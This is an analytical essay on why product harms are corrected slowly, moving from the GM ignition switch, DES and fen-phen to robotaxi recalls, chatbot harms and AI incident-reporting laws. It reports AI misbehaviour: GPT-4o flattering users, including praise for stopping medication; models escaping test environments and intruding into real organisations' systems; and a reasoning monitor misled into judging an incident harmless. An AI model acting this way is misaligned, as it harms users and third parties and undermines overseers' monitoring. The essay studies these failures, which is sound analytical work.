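The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, Saturn Ion and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A driver's knee or a heavy key ring could knock it out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch failed the company's specification, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. When drivers complained of stalling in 2004 and 2005, GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. GM's internal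 recall document, *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), later put the cost of fixing 778,563 cars at $41.3 million, or $53 each.

A car crash is as visible as a plane crash, but it rarely makes anyone suspect the manufacturer. More than 32,000 people died on American roads each year during this period, perhaps a dozen of them because of the switch. Many of the victims' crashes also had an obvious explanation. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). CNNMoney (2015) reports that in 74% of those deaths the driver or passengers were at least partly responsible, for example because they had been drinking or were not wearing seatbelts. CBS News' *Texas woman cleared of death linked to defective GM ignition switch* describes Candice Anderson, whose fiancé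 died when her Saturn Ion crashed in 2004 and the airbags did not deploy. She had a trace of anti-anxiety medicine in her blood, and a court convicted her over his death. She wondered for ten years whether she had killed him, until a judge cleared her.

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the evidence but didn't put it together. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at its parent department, the DOT, describes two of the reports it received. In September 2003 a driver reported hitting the keys with a knee and shutting off the engine, twice at 65 miles per hour on a freeway. Contractors filed the complaint under headlights. In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the ignition switch had probably moved and disabled the airbags.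 He had found five similar complaints on NHTSA's website. Two NHTSA employees reviewed his report that year, and neither noted the connection.

In November 2007 an NHTSA panel considered whether to investigate 29 crashes, including four deaths, in which airbags had failed to deploy. It declined, partly because an investigator had found that the Cobalt and Ion attracted about as many airbag complaints as similar cars. The panel also thought the drivers had not been wearing seatbelts. An employee who was supposed to keep watching for new cases left in 2008, and nobody took over. In 2012 GM began sending its reports in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read, and staff noticed only after the recall.

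The investigator's comparison was reasonable but used the wrong rate. How common an injury seems depends partly on how narrowly it is defined. Airbags don't deploy in many crashes, often because the impact was too slight or came from the wrong direction, so complaints about this have a high background rate. Crashes with the ignition switched to "accessory" are much rarer, and the trooper noticed that the ignition was in that position.

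GM also made the fault harder to find. A lawyer hired by the company found that an engineer had strengthened the switch in 2006 without changing its part number, according to a summary from the Senate Commerce Committee. For years, investigators could not understand why newer cars with apparently the same switch had so many fewer accidents. GM admitted that it knew from the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags and that it did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months, though the law allowed it only five days.

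If the trooper's report counts as the signal, it came just over four years after the first of these cars went on sale, and GM took another seven years to respond. GM paid the government $900 million to settle the criminal case. Its customers seemed largely unconcerned, since its US sales rose by 5.3% in 2014, the year of the recall (Michigan Public, 2015).

### DES

Doctors gave DES, the synthetic hormone at issue in the market-share liability cases, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1970 Arthur Herbst and his colleagues in Boston described seven young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Doctors had seen it in older women, but "none of us had heard of it in young people", Herbst recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*.

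The following April, Herbst's team published a comparison of eight patients with 32 women who did not have the cancer, four for each patient. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other women's mothers had. So in seven of the eight groups of five women, only one woman's mother had taken the drug. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that this woman would be the patient all seven times would be (1/5)⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Because the cancer was almost unknown at the patients' age, eight cases were enough to detect the link.

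Seven months later the FDA told doctors not to prescribe DES during pregnancy. Ibarreta and Swan, in *The DES story*, point out that other countries were much slower to act on the same evidence. The Dutch health ministry advised against it in 1974, France added a warning to the label in 1977, and there are reports of use in Spain as late as 1983.

Ibarreta and Swan also think the discovery was lucky. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters developed the cancer, and the patients happened to be at a hospital where doctors had prescribed a lot of DES. If they had been spread over several hospitals, doctors might not have made the connection. DES also made daughters more likely to have miscarriages, premature births and pregnancies outside the womb. These injuries were far more common than the cancer, but they have so many other causes that researchers probably linked them to DES only because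 the cancer had led them to look.

The correction was much slower when the harm was common. In 1953 a randomised trial found that DES did not prevent miscarriage. In 1978 researchers reanalysed the data, using statistical methods that had been available in 1953, and found that DES had increased the risk of the problems it was supposed to prevent. Because miscarriages are common, no doctor could tell that the drug had caused a particular one. The FDA acted on the cancer within seven months, but it had let doctors prescribe DES for 18 years after the trial found it useless, partly because US law did not require a drug to work until 1962.

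The FDA's swift response also came too late for most victims. American doctors had already prescribed DES to an estimated 4.8 million pregnant women, and daughters exposed before the response continued to develop cancer for years afterwards.

### Fen-phen and Vioxx

Fen-phen combined two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each drug to be taken alone for a few weeks, but in the 1990s doctors began prescribing them together for months at a time. In 1996 the agency also approved dexfenfluramine, a close relative of fenfluramine, for longer use. Between 1.2 and 4.7 million Americans took fenfluramine or dexfenfluramine, according to the CDC report *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997).

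On 8 July 1997 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported 24 women on fen-phen whose heart valves leaked. The FDA (1997) warned doctors the same day, while acknowledging there was no conclusive evidence that the drugs were responsible. Seven weeks later it knew of 82 cases, and use of the combination had already fallen by about 40%, according to the FDA's *"Fen-Phen" Update*. By comparison, Vioxx prescriptions fell by only 22% in two years. In early September doctors in five states sent the FDA heart scans of 284 patients who had no obvious history of heart disease. About a third had leaking valves, when at most 5% were expected to. The manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine on 15 September at the FDA's request, 69 days after the first warning.

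Vioxx is the closest comparison to fen-phen. The FDA oversaw both drugs within a few years of each other, and both damaged the heart. David Graham, who later led the Kaiser study of Vioxx, contributed to the CDC's report on fen-phen. Yet Merck took more than four years to withdraw Vioxx after sending the FDA the results of the VIGOR trial.

The evidence against fen-phen was weaker in most respects than that from VIGOR, a large randomised trial. The 1997 scans had no comparison group, and some clinics had scanned whichever patients were convenient. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories (1997), which sold both withdrawn drugs, told doctors that the data did not come from a thorough study and were "difficult to evaluate". Klein, in *Anorectic drugs and valvular heart disease*, called the withdrawal proper and prudent but wrote that nobody yet knew for certain whether the drugs caused valve disease. Later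 research suggests that they did, though perhaps less often than the first scans implied. Dahl, Allen and colleagues (2008), in *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, examined 5,743 former users and found leaking valves in 19.6% of the women and 11.8% of the men. Aortic valve leaks were more common in people who had taken the drugs for longer.

The main difference was that fen-phen's makers had no convenient alternative explanation for the valve damage, whereas Merck could argue that naproxen had prevented heart attacks in VIGOR. Middle-aged women rarely have such damage, and it looked like the damage caused by carcinoid tumours, which release serotonin. Fenfluramine also affects serotonin.

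Valve damage is also quicker to count because it stays visible on a scan. Doctors could check existing patients within weeks, while researchers studying heart attacks have to wait for them to happen. About 38 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise in valve damage from 5% to 33%, by the sample-size formula used for the sleeping pill, compared with about 2,000 for the one-year heart attack trial that Merck could have run.

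Still, a drug that causes a rare injury isn't always withdrawn quickly. Fenfluramine could also cause pulmonary hypertension, dangerously high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors reported two cases in 1981, according to the review *Fenfluramine*. A study published in 1996 found that people with the disease had 23 times the odds of having taken appetite suppressants, mainly dexfenfluramine, compared with people without it. The FDA approved dexfenfluramine that year. Without such drugs, the disease affects one or two people in a million each year, so even a 23-fold increase would injure fewer than 50 users in a million. Whether to withdraw a drug depends less on the relative risk than on how many people it injures and how much it helps the rest.

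France was also slow to act on the same kind of valve damage. Benfluorex, another relative of fenfluramine, had been on sale there since 1976 as a diabetes medicine. It left the Italian and Spanish markets in 2004 and 2005, according to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*, but it stayed on sale in France until 30 November 2009, twelve years after fenfluramine was withdrawn in the United States. *New drug regulations in France* cites estimates that benfluorex killed between 500 and 2,000 people.

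### Rival explanations

Differences in regulators' legal power to stop people using a product don't explain the DC-10 delay or the difference between fen-phen and Vioxx. The FAA could have issued its March 1974 order in June 1972. The FDA's powers barely changed between the two drugs, and in both cases the manufacturer withdrew the drug without a formal order.

The number of buyers doesn't explain much about the speed of correction either. Fen-phen had over a million users and was off the market in ten weeks, while the DC-10, flown by a few dozen airlines, took longer to fix. Having few owners makes a repair quicker to carry out, as it did with the MAX, but only after someone has decided to make the repair.

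These cases also don't support the idea that regulators move faster when people can switch to something else. The fen-phen problem was corrected faster than the Vioxx one, even though dieters had few alternatives and Vioxx users could have switched to Celebrex or an older painkiller. GM's recall took years, although its drivers needed only a better key.

Concealment prolonged some of the delays. But GM admitted hiding the danger for only 20 months of a seven-year delay in responding, and for most of the remaining time NHTSA had the trooper's report in its files. The NTSB had published the DC-10's fault, so nobody had to uncover it.

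Identifiable victims are a better explanation. The Windsor and Paris accidents involved the same aircraft model and the same fault, but the FAA acted only after the second, which killed 346 people. The comparison is imperfect, because the agency had a new head by then and the second accident had shown that voluntary repairs were not enough. Identifiable victims don't always bring a quick response, though. The MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash. GM's victims were also identifiable, but the police often blamed the driver.

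In every slow case, people could blame something other than the product. A baggage handler had forced the DC-10's door shut at Detroit. Boeing and the FAA blamed the MAX's pilots, the police blamed GM's drivers, and Merck credited naproxen. In France, doctors could mistake the damage from benfluorex for the effects of rheumatic fever. Nobody had a comparable explanation for the cancers in DES daughters or the leaking valves of women on fen-phen.

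The best single explanation of response lag may be whether the harm can be blamed on something other than the product. This overlaps with the background rate, because a common injury always has other possible causes. But it also covers the DC-10 and the MAX, whose accidents were extremely rare and could still be blamed on somebody's mistake. The explanation comes from these cases, so they can't also be used to test it.

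### Too few cases, chosen afterwards

Eight cases are too few to separate this many explanations, especially when several apply at once. The eight are also all famous, most of them because somebody eventually proved the harm or forced a correction. People discovered the harm from DES and fen-phen because the injuries were unusual. A drug that slightly raised the risk of a common disease, and that nobody ever suspected, could not be among the eight. Leaving out such drugs could make responses to hidden harms appear faster than they are.

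The dates also depend on judgement. If the signal for DES was the 1953 trial, the response lag was 18 years instead of seven months. Fen-phen's time to signal is about two years if we count from 1995, when many people were taking it, but 24 years if we count from fenfluramine's approval in 1973. The benfluorex figures assume that the 1997 evidence about fenfluramine should have been enough to judge benfluorex, a related drug, unsafe.

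A better test would follow every warning that a regulator received in a given year, starting before anyone knew which were real. Onakpoya and colleagues' study of drug withdrawals comes closer to this than looking at a handful of disasters does, and it found no sign that faster detection led to a faster response.

The table is consistent with this. The DC-10 had the shortest time to signal of the eight, but its response lag was three times that of DES, which had the longest time to signal.

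| Case | Latency | Background rate | Attribution | Time to signal | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 door | Minutes | Almost zero | Clear within weeks | 10 months | 21 months |
| 737 MAX | Minutes | Almost zero | Clear from flight data, but pilots blamed | 17 months | 4 months |
| GM switch | Seconds | High for fatal crashes | Drivers blamed | 4 years | 7 years |
| Vioxx | Under six months | 1.5 to 12 heart attacks per 1,000 person-years | Disputed because of naproxen | 19–25 months | 39–45 months |
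| Fen-phen | Months | At most 5% of adults | Distinctive damage | 2 years from wide use | 10 weeks |
| Benfluorex (France) | Months or years | Low, but higher in older people | Easily confused with rheumatic fever | 21 years | 12 years |
| DES | About 20 years | Almost zero in young women | Clear from eight patients | 24 years | 7 months |
| Social media | Unknown | 8% of US teenagers depressed in 2010 | Still disputed | 4 years, or no signal yet | 18 years, or action came first |

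## AI harms that show at once

Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* finds that robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, keep having the same kinds of accident. They should be among the easiest AI products to correct, because their cameras and logs record every failure and investigators don't have to search for the evidence. The operator also usually owns the whole fleet and can change the software in every car within days. The paper points to these same advantages.

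### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet while pulling over.

Cruise's crash report didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, said Cruise had shown its officials footage only up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody from the company had mentioned the dragging.

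The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the collision, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A human driver had caused the original accident, so Cruise might well have survived if it had described the dragging at once.

### Waymo's school buses and closed freeways

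Waymo, a sister company of Google, provides more than 95% of robotaxi rides in the United States. In mid-September 2025 it gave most of its fleet new software that sometimes wrongly treated a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus's way, so the car drove on while children might still be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the company's monitoring recorded the first case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 cars had a fix by 17 November.

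Waymo completed the repair eight weeks after the first known case, far faster than General Motors fixed its ignition switch, but the problem continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that new software was in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Waymo declined a request from Texas officials to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

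On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding, but for a different reason. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on, and the assistant wrongly answered no. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Talk1370 reports another Waymo violation on 25 March.

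Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks lasted longer. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, recalled 3,871 cars and began installing new software on 16 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

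By autumn Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company then issued two recalls, one for entering closed lanes and one for failing to obey people directing traffic. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep its cars off freeways.

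California issued its order seven months after the first Phoenix incident, and almost none of that time was spent detecting the problem. Waymo's safety committee was reviewing the Phoenix incidents by 20 April, but its repairs did not work well enough. Waymo therefore took about five weeks to correct the problem if the May restrictions count as a correction, but at least seven months if only a lasting fix counts.

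Flooded roads caused a similar problem. On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded road that it could not cross, and the company changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A month later it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and because its cars had driven into floodwater, SFist (2026) reports. Waymo had issued a recall for the same hazard two weeks before the suspension.

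### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, according to the company's own analysis. The analysis, reported in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

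An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

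The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Bauranov notes that Waymo had logged 200 million miles and two deaths by February 2026. At the US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect 2.2, so we can't tell from these figures whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the miles in its analysis came from cars that drove differently from today's.

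An average over all roads is even weaker evidence about freeway construction zones, where the cars have probably driven only a tiny fraction of their miles. By the rule of three, eleven closed-lane incidents without an injury are compatible with an injury rate as high as 27% per incident (3/11). California's order was therefore reasonable even if Waymo is safer than human drivers overall. It stopped the trips with the known fault and let the company keep operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

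### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI made its fastest well-known correction without an order from a regulator. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot excessively flattering. Users posted examples over the weekend, including one in which it praised someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after the release.

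According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It took a fairly mild safety shortcut by releasing the update anyway, because users in the trial appeared to like it.

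The correction was quick partly because one conversation was enough to reveal the fault and OpenAI could restore the old version without building anything new. Milder flattery is harder to notice and can't be fixed by restoring an old version, and many people enjoy it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. Plaintiffs have since blamed GPT-4o in lawsuits for suicides and delusions that developed over much longer periods.

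### Sexual images of real people

A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself online knows immediately that someone has harmed her. She may not know who made it or with which tool, and removing the tool from sale doesn't remove the copies people already have. DeepNude was an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its anonymous creator withdrew it in June 2019, a day after the magazine *Vice* wrote about it, but people continued to share the software and others built similar tools.

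The best-known later case was easier to trace because the chatbot posted the images under its own name. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited Grok's public image-making to paying users on 9 January 2026, and said on 14 January that it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation.

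The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters reporters who tested Grok soon afterwards could still get sexualised images of people, even when they told it that those people had not consented. Rival chatbots refused the same requests, which is some evidence that competition does not force every company to take the same shortcut.

An EU ban on AI tools for making such images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban came more than seven years after DeepNude, although nobody had seriously doubted that this kind of product did harm. Small, anonymous developers may ignore it, but large companies such as X would risk losing assets and users in Europe if they did.

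### Intrusions that went unnoticed for months

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began checking its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had entered the real systems of other organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

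The earliest of the three incidents dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic identified all three by 24 July and told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of the victims, and neither had detected anything. In one incident, a public software repository's automatic checks had removed a harmful file within about an hour, but nobody had traced the file to Anthropic.

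Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, an intrusion in January. The company found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a much wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work and left a full record of what the model did. Evidence of the intrusions was therefore available within a day or two of the start of a test, and nearly all the delay in detecting them came from nobody reading the records. The intrusions were sudden and attributable, like a crash, but nothing alerted anyone to them.

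Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In September it withdrew that view and concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Blaming the set-up was an easy mistake because the set-up was also faulty, just as it was easy to blame the MAX's pilots because they could have done more. But fixing only the internet connection would not have corrected the models' recklessness.

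The correction so far is partial. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic has also added automatic monitoring, and the new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour in tests. But one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the incident as having no real stakes.

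Other companies had similar failures, including those described in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Some researchers see these intrusions as warnings of worse to come.

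### Do visible failures discipline AI companies?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the hopeful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that races to cut safety have been extremely common, in industries such as steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. These races happened because companies could leave other people to pay for accidents, and they ended when regulation made the companies pay.

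Narayanan and Kapoor's main example from AI is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Tesla, also aggressive, faced lawsuits and investigations. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains why some of these companies did better than others. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, where harm is hard to attribute.

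Four companies are too few to establish the general rule, particularly when they also differed in money, technology and management. The cases above also allow a check on whether the faults went away once people noticed them.

| Failure | Who noticed, and when | First correction | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging | Cruise, within a day | Permit suspended after 22 days | Similar behaviour at other companies |
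| Waymo and school buses | Waymo, about a week after wide release | Software fixed within 8 weeks of first case | Yes, partly through human error |
| Waymo and closed freeways | Waymo, within 9 days of first incident | Freeway service paused after 5 weeks | Yes, in October |
| GPT-4o flattery | Users, within 2 days | Old version restored from day 3 | In milder forms |
| Grok sexual images | Users and victims, within days | Restrictions within about 2 weeks | Yes, in reporters' tests |
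| Claude intrusions | Anthropic, after 3 to 7 months | Cybersecurity tests stopped on the day the review began | In simulations, less often |

Most of these companies responded within weeks of learning about the problem, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But the first correction was often inadequate, and there is little sign that customers forced the companies to make it. Cruise's passengers had little chance to leave before the DMV stopped the service. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to 800 million that October. The organisations that Claude entered were not necessarily Anthropic's customers, so they may have had no business to take elsewhere.

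Robotaxi companies were also slow to learn from one another. Eight months after the Cruise collision, a Waymo hit a metal barrier, kept moving with the barrier attached, and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov finds further cases in federal records where robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. NHTSA can order a company to recall a faulty design, but it can't simply order every operator to test for the same dangerous behaviour. The FAA can give airlines such an order.

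The AI intrusions are a better example of a company learning from a rival. Anthropic started its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and it found three more within three days of OpenAI's announcement. Without that disclosure, the Claude intrusions might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Publishing a failure can therefore help reveal harm at other companies as well as warn customers.

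Visible failures make AI companies more careful, but this depends heavily on someone having the power to stop the product. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the "ever-present threat of license revocation" for keeping self-driving companies careful. California can suspend a robotaxi company's permit in a day, but it doesn't require a permit to release a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that regulation may fail if people adopt a product too quickly for officials to intervene, though they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. Grok's millions of images in 11 days show how quickly harm can accumulate when a company adds a feature to a network people already use.

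### Reporting deadlines

Lawmakers have tried to get unsafe products fixed faster by making companies report serious incidents. Five sets of rules cover most of the failures that an AI developer or robotaxi operator might have to report in the United States or the EU.

| Rules | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most powerful models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
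| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents, at large developers | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| EU code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for the most widespread harms and for critical infrastructure, 10 for deaths, 15 for others |
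| NHTSA's order on automated vehicles | Crashes | 5 days for the more serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones |

The EU code is voluntary, but it describes how companies can meet a legal duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

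California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

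The chatbot and intrusion cases in this section probably would not meet the law's definition. The Claude intrusions injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion of damage and, as far as Anthropic could tell, involved no attempt to deceive the company. Neither GPT-4o's flattery nor Grok's sexual images come close to meeting the definition. The law also applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained with fewer could fall outside it.

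The EU's definitions are wider and include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so Grok's images could qualify. The code's category for cybersecurity breaches comes closest to covering the intrusions. An incident still has to be serious, which excludes most near misses.

NHTSA's order has the same gap. Companies must report within five days when an automated car hits a cyclist, but not when one passes a school bus or enters roadworks without hitting anything. Waymo's monitoring, police citations and cameras on the buses revealed those failures. California has filled part of the gap. Its new rules require more data from operators and let emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

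A report also helps only if it is complete and reaches people who can act on it. Cruise reported its collision but left out the most important fact, and NHTSA later fined it $1.5 million for the omission. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its records. A report to California under SB 53 would not have done so, because the state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries.

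The deadlines in the AI laws also start only when a company learns of an incident. Three days after finding the first three intrusions, Anthropic told the organisations it had identified, and it published an account three days after that. A 72-hour deadline could have saved a few days at most, whereas checking test records every week could have saved months. A duty to report may give a company a reason not to check. To shorten the longest delay in these cases, the laws would have to require companies to monitor their models and keep the records, as airlines are required to carry flight recorders.

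## AI harms that build up slowly

When a Waymo drives into a closed lane, the car's records show the mistake. But if a teenager drifts away from her friends over a year of talking to a chatbot, she and the company that made it may both fail to notice. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that AI companies neglect such harms because they "surface slowly and attribute poorly".

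The table applies the causes of delay from the sleeping pill example to four possible harms of AI.

| Possible harm | How common it is anyway | Latency | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness and dependence | About a third of people in industrialised countries are lonely | Months or years | People without AI companions, who may differ in other ways |
| Loss of skill | Professionals have always made some mistakes | Months to lose the skill, perhaps years until it hurts someone | Shrinks as AI spreads through a profession |
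| Fewer jobs for the young | Youth hiring rises and falls with the economy | Months for hiring, years for careers | Occupations that AI affects less |
| Suicide and delusion | About 14 suicides a year per 100,000 Americans | Weeks or months | Non-users, whose mental health may differ |

The product also keeps changing, so a study that takes a year often describes a chatbot that its maker has already replaced.

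### Loneliness and dependence

In the best-known trial of how chatbots affect loneliness, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

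After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who typed. The difference was 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation, similar to the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks. People assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot.

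*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the study, saw other people less and depended more on the chatbot, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The researchers' preregistered questions were about voice and topic rather than time spent.

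The trial also can't show whether chatbots make people lonely, because everyone in it used one. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Trials with a comparison group have mostly found short-term relief. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session, and less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness chatbot had better well-being than students who were not given it. It also reviews a study in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had first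 met briefly in person.

Longer studies are less encouraging, but they did not randomly assign anyone to use a chatbot. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports on one that followed more than 2,000 people for 12 months and concluded that chatbots do not cure loneliness. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being. But people who were using the chatbots heavily a year later spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

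The effect by this route was tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with a fall of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being (0.17 × 0.14). Zhang and colleagues measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so the causation may run the other way, with unhappy people withdrawing from their friends and turning to a chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey.

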